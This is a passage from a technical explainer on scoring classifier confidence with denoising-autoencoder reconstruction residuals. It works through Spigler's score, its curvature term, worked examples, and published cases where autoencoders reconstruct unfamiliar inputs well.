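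Alain and Bengio's result for the Jacobian, which Spigler cites for his curvature term, has another gap. They proved it for a different training loss, which adds no noise and instead penalises large derivatives of $r$. They showed that the two losses agree as the noise shrinks, which makes the result plausible for denoising autoencoders but doesn't quite prove it. The covariance identity fills this gap when the noise is Gaussian, since it applies to the denoising loss itself at every noise level, although it describes the blurred density.

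Bengio, Yao and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized Denoising Auto-Encoders as Generative Models*, wanted a result for other kinds of noise, other losses and discrete data, and they proved a different kind of result. Their autoencoder learns the whole distribution of clean examples given a noisy one, not just the average. Starting from any example, one repeatedly adds noise and then draws a clean example from that learned distribution. With enough training data, and under some conditions that keep the process from getting stuck or wandering off, the examples drawn this way follow the data distribution in the long run.

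Spigler cites this paper for the claim that the residual formula holds for any noise and any loss that can be interpreted as a log-likelihood, but Bengio and colleagues did not prove that. Their theorem concerns the long-run behaviour of a sampling process and gives no formula for the residual. The error matters little for Spigler's own experiments, which used Gaussian noise, but it would matter for someone who applied his score to an autoencoder trained on images with erased pixels.

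### A slope is not a height

Ideally, a detector would measure how probable an input is, but the residual gives only the slope of the log-density. Alain and Bengio argue that the reconstruction error is the length of the gradient of an energy, a quantity that is low where the density is high. Some researchers had earlier treated the error as the energy itself.

The table compares both quantities for two inputs, using the elongated two-dimensional data above. One input lies 5 units from the mean along the data's long axis, and the other lies 0.2 units from the mean along its short axis.

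| Input | Residual length | Blurred density, as a share of its peak |
|---|---|---|
| 5 units along | 0.19 | 0.000006 |
| 0.2 units across | 0.20 | 0.61 |

A detector that uses the residual scores the two inputs as equally unfamiliar, although their densities differ by a factor of about 100,000. Neither belongs to the data, since the first is 5 standard deviations out and the second is 20, before blurring. The residual depends almost entirely on an input's distance from the data along the narrow direction, and a large departure in a direction where the data already vary adds little to it.

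Alain and Bengio compare two inputs by adding up the slope along a path between them, which gives the difference between their log-densities. In the one-number example the slope is $-20x$, and adding it up from 0 to 0.3 gives −0.9, so the blurred density at 0.3 is $e^{-0.9}$, or 41%, of its value at the mean. The method requires many evaluations of the network, and the network has to be accurate along the whole path, which between a 6 and a 9 would include images that resemble neither digit.

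Because a denoising autoencoder learns the slope of the log density and not its height, it has the advantage that a rare class need not look unfamiliar. If only 1% of the training digits were 6s, the density near a typical 6 would be low compared with that near a typical 0. But if the two groups lie far enough apart, the slope near the 6 would be about the same as if half the digits were 6s, because multiplying the density by a constant does not change the slope of its logarithm. For the same reason, a small group of corrupted images left in the training set by mistake need not look unfamiliar either.

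A more serious problem is that a slope can be 0 in places other than a peak. Alain and Bengio trained a denoising autoencoder on 10,000 points along a two-dimensional spiral and drew the residuals as arrows. The arrows near the spiral pointed towards its nearest part, and the closest ones had almost no length. The arrows also shrank halfway between two arms of the spiral, where there were no data, because the arrows on either side pointed in opposite directions.

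Samples can be rare even at a true peak of the density. *SCOPED* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) gives the example of a Gaussian in many dimensions, whose density is highest at the mean although almost all samples lie in a thin shell around it. For 784 independent pixels with a standard deviation of 0.1, the shell has a radius of about $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$. With noise of standard deviation 0.2, the residual is 0.8 times the distance from the mean, so its length is about 2.2 for a typical sample and 0 at the mean. A detector that treats short residuals as a sign of familiarity would rate the mean as more familiar than any real example. Natural images are not Gaussian, but a featureless average image could well be rated too familiar for the same reason.

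### What changes with a real network

The derivation concerns the best possible denoiser for the whole training distribution. A real network learns from a finite set of examples, and it would be a bad idea for it to denoise those perfectly. The density of the noisy training set consists of one Gaussian blob around each of its $n$ examples, so the best reconstruction for that set is

$$r(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, c_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-\lVert x - c_i \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert x - c_j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2}}$$

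When the noise is small compared with the distances between training examples, nearly all the weight falls on the one closest to the input. The network would then replace every input with a training image, so the reconstruction error of a new, valid 6 would be its distance from the nearest training image. A useful denoising autoencoder has to estimate the density between its training examples, and the derivation doesn't determine how it does so.

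In high dimensions, the noisy copies used for training also lie within a narrow range of distances from their originals. Noise of 0.2 on each of 784 pixels moves an image by about 5.6, and nearly every noisy copy lies between 5.2 and 6 from its original. A network trained only at that noise level therefore almost never receives a clean image, even though the detector gives it clean images at test time. It may still reconstruct them well, since neural networks often perform reasonably on inputs slightly outside their training data, but the training loss hardly depends on those reconstructions.

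If the training noise is too large, the network learns a blurred density without fine detail. Alain and Bengio saw mild blurring even at a noise level of 0.1 on data that ranged from about −1.5 to 1.5. If the noise is too small, the network gets no training inputs far from the data, and its residuals there can point anywhere. In one of Alain and Bengio's failed networks, the arrows converged on a spot away from the spiral, so the residual was 0 where there was no data. Training with larger noise usually removed such spots. They published the two spiral networks whose arrows looked best out of several training runs, so training may not reliably produce results as good as those pictures.

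In practice people tend to use a lot of noise. Bengio and colleagues report the best results with noise comparable to the range of the inputs, and Spigler also found that larger noise worked best. Both papers cite the residual formula in the limit of small noise, which is far from these settings, so in these cases the residual is better read as the slope of the blurred density.

The network's architecture can also keep it from reaching the ideal. If its code has 32 numbers and the image has 784 pixels, small changes to any input in at least 752 independent directions have no effect on the reconstruction. The ideal Jacobian is close to 0 only in directions where the data vary much less than the noise. A short code therefore does little harm when the data vary appreciably in only a few directions, but it distorts both the residual and the curvature when they vary in many.

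The ideal Jacobian must also be symmetric, because a covariance matrix is symmetric. This means that a change in pixel 5 affects the output at pixel 9 exactly as much as the same change in pixel 9 affects the output at pixel 5. Alain and Bengio note that a simple autoencoder with one hidden layer is guaranteed to have a symmetric Jacobian only if its decoder uses the transpose of the encoder's weights (tied weights). But they got much better results with separate weights, and concluded that flexibility matters more than exact symmetry. Spigler tried both on MNIST, found almost no difference, and used tied weights for the rest of his experiments to reduce the number of parameters.

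## Turning the residual into a confidence score

Engineers used reconstruction error as a warning sign long before anyone connected it to the slope of a density. Pomerleau's *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, from the early 1990s, described a neural network that steered a test vehicle from camera images of the road. Its hidden layer fed two sets of outputs, one for the steering direction and one for a copy of the 30-by-32 image. The network learned from several hundred images recorded during about three minutes of human driving. The hidden layer had too few units to encode every possible image, so the network copied familiar roads well and unfamiliar ones badly.

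Pomerleau tested a network trained on one-lane roads along a quarter-mile stretch that began as a single lane and became a two-lane street. The reconstruction error correlated strongly with the steering error (0.92), but this result comes from one short stretch, and much of the correlation could be due to the single change of road. The system drove more slowly when the reconstruction error rose and also used that error to choose between networks trained for different roads.

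Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck, in *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification*, used the residual to assign labels. They trained an autoencoder only on examples of one class and accepted a new input as a member if the network could reconstruct it. A later paper, *Supervised Versus Unsupervised Binary-Learning by Feedforward Neural Networks*, compares this method with an ordinary supervised network on three real-world problems. The autoencoder was more accurate on two and equally accurate on the third.

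Spigler's score starts from the same error, with two main differences. He adds noise in training, which links the residual to the density, and he corrects for places where a short residual is misleading.

### The formula

Spigler defines the confidence score of an input $x$ as

$$\tilde{c}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\alpha}{D}\, \lVert r(x) - x \rVert\right) \Gamma(x)$$

Here $D$ is the number of values in the input (784 for an MNIST digit), and $\lVert r(x) - x \rVert$ is the length of the residual, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values. The positive constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly confidence falls as the residual gets longer. If the network returns the input unchanged, the exponential is 1.

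The second factor, $\Gamma$, is the curvature term. It depends on the average slope of the reconstruction:

$$\gamma(x) = \frac{1}{D} \sum_{i=1}^{D} \left( \frac{\partial r_i}{\partial x_i} - 1 \right), \qquad \Gamma(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \gamma(x) \le 0 \\ e^{-\beta \gamma(x)} & \text{if } \gamma(x) > 0 \end{cases}$$

These derivatives lie on the diagonal of the Jacobian, so $\gamma$ is proportional to the average curvature of the log-density over all $D$ directions. Near a peak, the log-density curves downwards, so $\gamma$ is negative and $\Gamma$ has no effect. Where the log-density curves upwards on average, $\Gamma$ lowers the confidence, and the constant $\beta$ controls how much.

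Finally, the system multiplies every output of the classifier by the confidence score:

$$\tilde{y}_k = \tilde{c}(x)\, y_k$$

where $y_k$ is the softmax probability of class $k$. Suppose that the classifier for 0s and 6s gives a 9 a probability of 95% for "6", and that the denoising autoencoder moves the 9 by 5 units (an invented figure). With $\alpha = 20$ and $\Gamma = 1$, the confidence score is $e^{-20 \times 5 / 784} \approx 0.88$. The output for "6" falls to about 84%, and the output for "0" falls from 5% to about 4%. With a threshold of 90%, the system would have accepted the original label but rejects the scaled one.

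The scaled outputs add up to less than 1. Spigler notes that one can treat the shortfall, here 12%, as the probability of an implicit "reject" option.

It is easier to see how the parts trade off after taking logarithms:

$$\ln \tilde{y}_k = \ln y_k - \frac{\alpha}{D} \lVert r(x) - x \rVert - \beta \max(\gamma(x), 0)$$

An input's confidence score falls when the classifier's prediction is uncertain, when the residual is long, or when the log-density curves upwards, and these reductions add up.

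$\alpha$ is hard to carry over from one dataset to another because the formula divides the length of the residual by $D$. If every value in the input is off by 0.1, the residual has length $0.1\sqrt{D}$, and dividing by $D$ leaves $0.1 / \sqrt{D}$. The same error per value therefore gives a result about 20 times smaller for an MNIST image than for a two-dimensional input. Spigler widened this difference by using an $\alpha$ of 40 in two dimensions but only 20 or 3 on MNIST.

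The residual's length also differs from Pomerleau's measure, which was 1 minus the correlation between the image and its copy. Pomerleau chose correlation because it ignores changes in average brightness and contrast, which could occur even on a familiar road. These changes can affect the residual's length, so if the autoencoder fails to reproduce an unusually dark scan of a 6, the scan gets a lower confidence score even though it still shows a 6.

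### What a threshold accepts

With $\Gamma = 1$, solving for the residual gives the longest one that the system accepts at a threshold $t$:

$$\lVert r(x) - x \rVert \le \frac{D}{\alpha} \ln \frac{y_k}{t}$$

where $k$ is the predicted class. For a classifier that is completely certain, $y_k = 1$. Spigler used $\alpha = 20$ with a threshold of 90% and $\alpha = 3$ with a threshold of 99%. The table shows the limits for these two pairs and for the two combinations he did not use.

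| | Threshold 90% | Threshold 99% |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 3$ | 27.5 | 2.63 |
| $\alpha = 20$ | 4.13 | 0.39 |

These lengths are easier to judge as errors per pixel. A limit of 2.63 allows a typical error of 0.09 in each of the 784 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a limit of 4.13 allows 0.15.

The unused combinations show why $\alpha$ has to change with the threshold. Two images of this size can be at most 28 apart, so with $\alpha = 3$ and a threshold of 90% the system would accept nearly any residual. With $\alpha = 20$ and a threshold of 99% it would accept an average error of at most 0.014 per pixel and would probably reject many valid digits.

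Spigler's results at 90% and 99% therefore come from two different scores, not from one score read at two thresholds. The 99% setting is stricter, but only by a factor of about 1.6 in residual length. The percentages alone are a poor guide to how strict the detector is.

The permitted residual also shrinks when the classifier is less than certain. At the 99% setting, a classifier output of 99.5% halves it to 1.32, and an output below 99% leads to rejection even if the autoencoder reconstructs the input perfectly. A high threshold thus rejects inputs whose class is ambiguous as well as unfamiliar ones. A user may want both rejected, but the score combines two kinds of uncertainty that the autoencoder could have been used to separate.

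When $\Gamma$ is 1, $\alpha$ does not affect how the confidence score alone ranks inputs. A longer residual always means a lower score, so the AUROC is the same for every positive $\alpha$ and equals that of the reconstruction error.

Once the score includes the classifier's output, $\alpha$ effectively sets how much the residual counts relative to the classifier's uncertainty, so changing it can change which input ranks as more familiar. For example, one input might have a classifier output of 99.9% and a residual of 5, and another an output of 95% and a residual of 2. With $\alpha = 3$, their scaled outputs are 98.0% and 94.3%, so the first ranks as more familiar. With $\alpha = 20$, they are 87.9% and 90.3%, so the second does.

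### A shared encoder

Spigler uses one network for both classification and detection. For MNIST, the shared encoder has two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, followed by a layer that outputs a code of 400 numbers. A softmax layer classifies the digit from this code, and a decoder reconstructs the image from the same code.

Training minimises the classification loss and the reconstruction loss together. Spigler added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the inputs and trained for 100 passes through the data. With tied weights, the whole system has 1.31 million parameters, the same to three significant digits as the plain classifier. A decoder with its own weights would double that to 2.62 million.

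Sharing the code between the classifier and the decoder helps detect unfamiliar inputs. Suppose an unfamiliar image produces the code of a typical 6. The classifier receives only the code, so it returns "6" with high confidence. The decoder also receives only the code, so it reconstructs a typical 6, and the residual is the difference between that 6 and the unfamiliar image. A separate autoencoder might reproduce the image well, in which case its residual would be too small to reveal the classifier's mistake.

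A drawback of a shared encoder is that it is trained to balance two losses, while the residual formula describes a network that minimises the denoising loss alone. The encoder may drop details that do not help to tell the digits apart, and the residual then reflects those omissions as well as the slope of the density.

Pomerleau had worried about the reverse problem, that reconstruction would force the hidden units to encode features irrelevant to steering. He saw no such harm in his tests but suggested using separate hidden units if it occurred. In Spigler's tests, the compromise slightly reduced the classifier's accuracy before any threshold was applied, from 99.35% to 98.98%.

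The score doesn't require this design. Spigler says that a separate autoencoder would also work, possibly better, and that the classifier need not be a neural network. He also suggests placing the autoencoder on top of a large pretrained network, so that it reconstructs that network's features instead of raw pixels. He used the shared version mainly to keep the comparison with the plain classifier fair in terms of model size.

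### Why a short residual is not enough

The residual can also shrink where there are no data, as in Alain and Bengio's spiral example. A one-dimensional example shows how the curvature term distinguishes such a gap from a peak. Suppose half the data cluster around −1 and half around +1, each group with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2.

If the denoiser knew that an input came from the cluster at +1, it would keep a fifth of the deviation from the centre, as in the earlier one-number example, and return $0.2x + 0.8$. For the cluster at −1 it would return $0.2x - 0.8$. It doesn't know the cluster, so it averages the two answers according to how probable each cluster is given $x$. The difference between those two probabilities is $\tanh(20x)$, which rises from −1 to 1 as $x$ crosses the gap. The best reconstruction is therefore

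$$r(x) = 0.2x + 0.8 \tanh(20x)$$

The table follows an input from the centre of one cluster into the gap, with $\beta = 5$.

| Input $x$ | Reconstruction | Residual | Slope of $r$ | $\Gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 1.33 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.2 | about $10^{-33}$ |

The residual grows as the input leaves a cluster, which is what a detector needs. But at the midpoint between the two clusters, their pulls cancel and the residual drops back to 0. The residual alone therefore can't distinguish the midpoint, where data between the clusters is sparsest, from the centre of either cluster.

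The midpoint can be detected from the slope. The autoencoder moves an input slightly to the right of the midpoint most of the way to +1, and one slightly to the left most of the way to −1, so a tiny change in the input changes the reconstruction 16.2 times as much. Subtracting 1 gives $\gamma = 15.2$, and $\Gamma$ reduces the confidence to almost zero.

In one dimension, $\Gamma$ starts to act at the point where the residual stops being informative. The residual is longest at $x \approx 0.11$, where the slope of $r$ equals 1. Between there and the midpoint, the residual gets shorter as $x$ moves deeper into the gap, and $\gamma$ is positive throughout.

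### Three rings in a plane

Spigler first tested the score on two-dimensional data. The three classes were rings centred at (−1, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), each with an inner radius of 0.6 and a thickness of 0.1. The network had two inputs and two hidden layers of 200 units. These layers were wide enough for the network to copy its input, so the noise, again with a standard deviation of 0.2, was needed to prevent copying. Spigler set $\alpha$ to 40 and $\beta$ to 5.

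The classifier on its own divided the whole plane between the three classes, including the empty middle of each ring and all the space outside. Scaling its outputs by the confidence score left high values only on and near the rings. Spigler presents these results as coloured maps, without an error rate, so they show that the method can work but not how reliably.

The rings are a good test of the curvature term because they contain two kinds of false peak. One is at the centre of a ring, where the pulls from all sides cancel. By calculation, an ideal denoiser's reconstruction would change there about 5.1 times as fast as the input in every direction, so $\gamma$ is about 4.1 and $\Gamma$ is about a billionth.

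Halfway between two neighbouring rings, at (0, 1), there is a saddle point. The log-density curves upwards along the line that joins the rings and downwards across it. The two slopes of the ideal reconstruction are about 3.3 and 0.64, which gives

$$\gamma \approx \frac{(3.3 - 1) + (0.64 - 1)}{2} \approx 1.0$$

and $\Gamma \approx 0.007$. The score rejects this point too, but only because the upward curvature outweighs the downward curvature in the average.

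The same calculation suggests that valid points get quite unequal scores. The noise is twice as wide as a ring, so a noisy point could have come from anywhere along a stretch of the ring. An ideal denoiser returns the average of these possible origins, which lies closer to the ring's centre than the stretch itself because the stretch is curved. It would therefore pull a point on the outer edge inwards by about 0.08, for a confidence of about 0.2. A point on the inner edge would get about 0.7, even though both points are equally likely in the training data. A smaller $\alpha$ would narrow this difference but also widen the accepted region around the rings.

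Spigler says in his discussion that false peaks may be a limited problem if more complex data behave like the rings, but he leaves open whether they do.

### The average curvature in many dimensions

One reason to doubt it is that $\Gamma$ depends on the average curvature, and images have hundreds of dimensions. The following calculation is not in Spigler's paper, but it uses only his formula and the two clusters.

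Give each example 784 values instead of one. The two cluster centres are still 2 apart, and each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction. Along the line between the centres, the slope of the reconstruction at the midpoint is 16.2, as before. In each of the other 783 directions the two clusters look the same, so the denoiser shrinks deviations as it would for a single cluster, with a slope of 0.2. The average is

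$$\gamma = \frac{(16.2 - 1) + 783 \times (0.2 - 1)}{784} \approx -0.78$$

This is negative, so $\Gamma = 1$. The residual at the midpoint is still 0, so the confidence score is exactly 1, even though the midpoint is ten standard deviations from both clusters along the line that joins them.

As in the earlier Gaussian case, a typical real example has a residual of about 2.2, which gives it a lower confidence, 0.991 with $\alpha = 3$. The detector would therefore rank a point in the empty gap above nearly every valid input.

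The classifier then determines whether the whole system accepts the midpoint. If the clusters belong to different classes, the classifier may well give each about 50%, which is below the threshold. If they are two variants of one class, such as 7s with and without a crossbar, the classifier gives that class a high probability and the system accepts the midpoint.

The average turns positive if the clusters are far enough apart. With half the separation written as $a$, the slope along the line between them is $0.2 + 16a^2$, and $\gamma$ is above 0 only when

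$$a > \sqrt{D\,(0.1^2 + 0.2^2)} \approx 6.3$$

The right-hand side is also the typical distance between a cluster's centre and its noisy examples. So the curvature term rejects the midpoint only if the midpoint is further from each centre than that cluster's noisy examples usually are. In one dimension the corresponding limit is 0.22, which is why the term worked so well in the first example.

This threshold assumes that both clusters have the same spread in every direction, which is not true of images. More generally, the covariance identity implies that $\gamma$ is positive only if the total variance of the clean example given the input exceeds $D\sigma^2$. For an MNIST digit and noise of 0.2, $D\sigma^2$ is about 31, so the root-mean-square distance from the reconstruction to the plausible originals would have to exceed 5.6, which is as far as the noise typically moves an image. An input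 can easily fall between two variants of a digit without meeting that condition.

The condition is even harder to meet in Spigler's network. Its code has 400 numbers, so at least 384 of the Jacobian's 784 eigenvalues are 0, and the others must average more than 1.96 for $\gamma$ to be positive. For most images, $\Gamma$ may well equal 1, in which case the score ranks them by reconstruction error alone.

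A detector could use the largest slope in any direction instead of the average. This would detect the midpoint as clearly in 784 dimensions as in one, since the largest slope there is still 16.2. But it would also penalise any valid input with a single uncertain feature, such as a faint crossbar, so it would need to be tested separately. SCOPED, a later detector based on a diffusion model, also uses curvature.

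### How to read the score

The curvature term can only lower the confidence, and some of the inputs it penalises are valid. If the one-dimensional clusters are moved closer together, to −0.25 and +0.25, the data density at the midpoint is about 9% of its peak value, so examples there are uncommon but do occur. The slope of the reconstruction there is 1.2, and with $\beta = 5$ the curvature term reduces their confidence to 0.37. Lowering $\beta$ would penalise these examples less, but it would also make the score less effective at rejecting inputs in real gaps.

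Spigler also cautions that he did not design the score as an estimate of probability, despite the "reject" interpretation. Changing $\alpha$ changes the score even when the input and network stay the same. For the typical cluster member with a residual of 2.2, the score is 0.991 with $\alpha = 3$ and 0.944 with $\alpha = 20$. To read the score as the chance that an input is familiar, a user would have to check it against held-out valid inputs and a realistic sample of unfamiliar ones.

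The journal version, published in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* in 2019, describes the method slightly differently. According to the original abstract, as preserved in Spigler's university record, the score finds regions close to the training distribution "by approximately identifying its local maxima". The journal abstract refers to the reconstruction error instead. It also mentions tests on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing pictures in the same format as the digits.

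## When unfamiliar inputs are reconstructed well

Spigler's score rejects a confidently labelled input mainly when the autoencoder changes it. If the autoencoder returns an unfamiliar input almost unchanged, the system accepts the input and its wrong label. Sometimes this happens because a real network behaves unpredictably away from its training data, and a better design might correct that. In other cases, even an ideal denoiser would reconstruct the unfamiliar input better than it reconstructs a valid input.

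### Far from the data

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, show that an autoencoder can perfectly reconstruct inputs far from all its training examples. They begin with a linear autoencoder, in which the encoder and decoder each multiply by a matrix and do nothing else. If the code has $d$ numbers, the best such network projects each input onto the $d$ directions in which the data vary most. Suppose the data have a mean of 0, and let the columns of $V$ be those directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The reconstruction is then $r(x) = V V^\top x$. For any list of $d$ numbers $u$, the input $Vu$ gives

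$$r(Vu) = V V^\top V u = V u$$

because $V^\top V$ is the identity matrix. The error is 0 however large the numbers in $u$ are. Moving outwards from the edge of the data in one of these directions therefore leads to inputs as far away as one likes that the network still copies exactly. The argument goes back to a 1988 paper by Bourlard and Kamp.

Suppose the training data are pairs of nearly equal numbers. The best one-number code is essentially the average of the pair, and the decoder returns that average twice. A valid pair such as (0.5, 0.6) becomes (0.55, 0.55), with a squared error of 0.005. The pair (100, 100) comes back unchanged, so the detector rates it as more familiar than the valid pair.

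ReLU autoencoders can fail in the same way because, far enough from the data, they become linear functions plus a constant, as Hein and colleagues' classifiers do. If the encoder and decoder don't match perfectly there, the reconstruction error grows with distance, but it can grow slowly.

Bouman and Heskes trained small autoencoders, whose code was a single number, on points in a plane. For one Gaussian cluster of 100 points, they found an area well outside the data with a squared error below 0.1, lower than in much of the area the data occupied. For points along a noisy parabola, the areas of low error outside the data were larger still. With two clusters, the network also reconstructed an area between them well. Sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, kept the low-error area around a single cluster from extending beyond the data. With two clusters, a band of low error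 remained in the gap even with these units.

They then trained autoencoders on a few MNIST digits, with a code of only two numbers to rule out simple copying. To look for failures, they decoded a grid of codes into artificial images, passed each image through the autoencoder and recorded the reconstruction error. The table shows the results for one image from each of two networks.

| Training digits | Error on the artificial image | Smallest error on a training image |
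|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 and 7 | 0.014 | 8.47 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.022 | 1.61 |

(These figures are presumably sums over the pixels, since an average squared error could not exceed 1.) The first image shares some strokes with the training digits but resembles none of them. The second mixes features of a 0 and a 1, and its code lies at the boundary between the two classes.

The gaps are very large, partly because the comparison favours the artificial images. A decoder with a two-number code can produce only a two-dimensional family of images, and the search covered only that family. Real digits vary in many more ways, so the network always loses some of their detail. The experiment shows that such failures exist but does not measure how often an unfamiliar input from another source would cause one.

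Whether the failures appeared depended on the choice of digits and on the random starting weights. Some areas of low error disappeared after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. One such area contained slanted 1s, which are uncommon but valid. Bouman and Heskes recommend that users search their own autoencoders for failures, using gradient methods when the code is too long to search with a grid, although a search that finds no failures does not prove that there are none.

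Training with noise should help, at least near the data, although those experiments did not include it. In the earlier example of elongated data, the ideal residual keeps growing along the data's long axis, but only about 1/26 as fast as across it. A real denoising autoencoder is trained on almost no inputs far out along that axis, so even this slow growth is not guaranteed.

### Codes that are too long or too short

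A longer code would have reduced the errors on valid digits in the MNIST experiment, but it would also have made unfamiliar images easier to reconstruct. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) measured this trade-off in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*. They trained autoencoders with codes of 2 to 798 numbers, each on a single MNIST digit, and tested how well the reconstruction error separated that digit from the other nine. The table shows some results for networks trained on 2s. The last column is for a combined score, explained below.

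| Numbers in the code | AUROC, error only | Other digits accepted at the 95% setting, error only | AUROC, combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.872 | 75.1% | 0.820 |
| 4 | 0.900 | 47.4% | 0.918 |
| 16 | 0.827 | 100.0% | 0.938 |
| 64 | 0.696 | 100.0% | 0.937 |
| 256 | 0.699 | 100.0% | 0.787 |
| 798 | 0.652 | 100.0% | 0.599 |

The reconstruction error worked best with four numbers. With 16, the AUROC was still 0.827, but the network reconstructed at least 5% of the 2s worse than almost all the digits it had never been trained on. A threshold that accepted 95% of the 2s therefore also accepted almost all the other digits.

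The effect depends heavily on the digit. Networks trained on 1s had an AUROC of at least 0.998 at every code length, even with a code long enough to copy the whole image. Networks trained on 8s reached only 0.778, even at the code length where reconstruction error worked best. This is probably because a 1 is simpler than the other digits and an 8 is more complex, so the errors partly reflect each digit's complexity.

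Denouden and colleagues argue that a small error isn't enough and that the input's code should also resemble the training codes. They measure this with the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the mean in standard deviations, adjusted for correlations:

$$M(z) = \sqrt{(z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)}$$

Here $z$ is the code of the input, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance matrix of the training codes. The combined score adds this distance to the reconstruction error, after dividing each by its standard deviation on held-out valid inputs. It would flag the pair (100, 100), whose code of 100 is far from any training code.

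At the code length that worked best for the plain error, the combined score had a higher AUROC for eight of the ten digits. It did much worse on 5s, scoring 0.802 against 0.920 for the plain error, but only because the plain error's best code had just two numbers. With 32 numbers, the combined score reached 0.944. The combined score is also less sensitive to code length, staying above 0.92 for 2s with codes of 8 to 64 numbers, but it still did poorly with the longest codes.

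Each of these networks had only one familiar class. With several classes, the mean of all the codes can fall in a gap between them, and an unfamiliar input in that gap would be close to the mean. The image that mixed a 0 and a 1 is a plausible example. Based on their experiments, Bouman and Heskes also doubt that distance in the code space is a reliable safeguard. Denouden and colleagues left both multiple classes and denoising autoencoders to future work. Denoising matters here because Spigler's code had 400 numbers. Most of these networks did badly with codes of that length, so his detector had to rely on the noise to prevent copying.

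*Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhou, 2022) proposes compressing the code as strongly as possible. As with Spigler's shared encoder, an unfamiliar input that gets the code of a valid example should have a large reconstruction error. But the error may be small if the code lies outside the range of valid codes. For instance, an autoencoder without constant terms reproduces an all-black image perfectly because it maps zeros to zeros. Strong compression is meant to pack the valid codes into a small, known region, so that a simple test can recognise codes outside it.

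A short code cannot hold all the detail of a photograph. Zhou therefore reconstructs the features in the last hidden layer of a trained classifier, which contain less irrelevant detail than the pixels. The encoder turns these features into logits and then into softmax probabilities. One decoder recovers the features from the logits and another recovers the logits from the probabilities, so each has to restore only what one step removed. The final score is the product of three numbers, based on the two reconstruction errors and the highest softmax probability.

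Moving to features made the detector worse at first. The table shows the AUROC when the familiar pictures came from CIFAR-100 and the unfamiliar ones were either cropped scenes from LSUN or shrunken pictures from ImageNet.

| Version of the detector | LSUN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, ordinary error | 0.700 | 0.894 |
| Features, ordinary error | 0.075 | 0.801 |
| Features, error divided by their length | 0.981 | 0.952 |
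| Zhou's full method | 0.990 | 0.984 |

An AUROC of 0.075 means that the network nearly always reconstructed the features of unfamiliar pictures better. Classifiers tend to produce weaker features for such pictures, as Dietterich and Guyer also found, and a short list of weak features leaves less room for error. Within one of its linear regions, a ReLU autoencoder computes $r(x) = Ax + b$, so

$$\lVert x - r(x) \rVert \le \lVert I - A \rVert\, \lVert x \rVert + \lVert b \rVert$$

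and the largest possible error shrinks with the length of $x$. Dividing the error by that length corrects for this.

The method works best when the classifier is very confident on valid pictures. Zhou encouraged this by training the classifier without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. On CIFAR-100, this lowered one network's accuracy from 78% to 77% but another's from 77% to 72%, and the detector did less well with the second network. Zhou's benchmark tests used pictures from separate collections, such as scenes, and did not include the harder comparison between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

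### Inputs that are easy to denoise

A small reconstruction error shows that an input was easy to denoise, but not that it belongs to the training distribution. Javid and colleagues distinguish these two properties mathematically for a detector that adds noise to a test input, denoises it and measures the squared distance from the original.

Let $p$ be the training distribution and $q$ an unfamiliar one, and let $r_p$ and $r_q$ be the ideal denoisers for each. The detector uses $r_p$ for every input, because $q$ is unknown in practice. Write $E_p$ and $E_q$ for its average errors on inputs from the two distributions. Write $V_p$ and $V_q$ for the average errors when each distribution has its own ideal denoiser. Then

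$$E_q - E_p = \underbrace{(V_q - V_p)}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q \lVert r_q(x) - r_p(x) \rVert^2}_{\text{mismatch}}$$

The proof takes three steps:

1. On familiar inputs the detector already uses the ideal denoiser, so $E_p = V_p$.
2. On unfamiliar inputs, split the error into $c - r_p(x) = (c - r_q(x)) + (r_q(x) - r_p(x))$, where $c$ is the clean input and $x$ its noisy copy.
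3. Square this and take the average. Since $r_q(x)$ is the average of $c$ given $x$, the product of the two parts averages to 0, which leaves $E_q = V_q + \text{mismatch}$.

By the residual formula, the mismatch is $\sigma^4$ times the average squared difference between the log-density slopes of the two noisy distributions. It is never negative, and it is the part useful for detection. If the difference in difficulty is negative and larger in size than the mismatch, unfamiliar inputs get smaller errors on average than familiar ones.

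The earlier one-number example, with noise of standard deviation 0.2, shows how easily this happens. The ideal denoiser there multiplies its input by 0.2 and has an average squared error of 0.008. Suppose that the unfamiliar input is always exactly 0. Its own ideal denoiser would return 0 every time, so $V_q = 0$. The familiar denoiser returns a fifth of the noise, which gives a mismatch of $0.2^2 \times 0.2^2 = 0.0016$. The gap is

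$$E_q - E_p = (0 - 0.008) + 0.0016 = -0.0064$$

so the constant input has only a fifth of the average error of the familiar data. No amount of extra training would help, because this denoiser is already ideal.

Javid and colleagues checked the explanation on photographs. For denoisers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they chose pictures of house numbers as the unfamiliar set because these gave the most strongly reversed errors in their benchmark. They trained another denoiser on the house numbers to estimate the two terms. The house numbers were easier to denoise, and the mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of that advantage. The sum of the estimated terms was within 8.3% of the observed gap, so the explanation fits well. Because they chose the two worst pairs, the experiment does not show how common the problem is.

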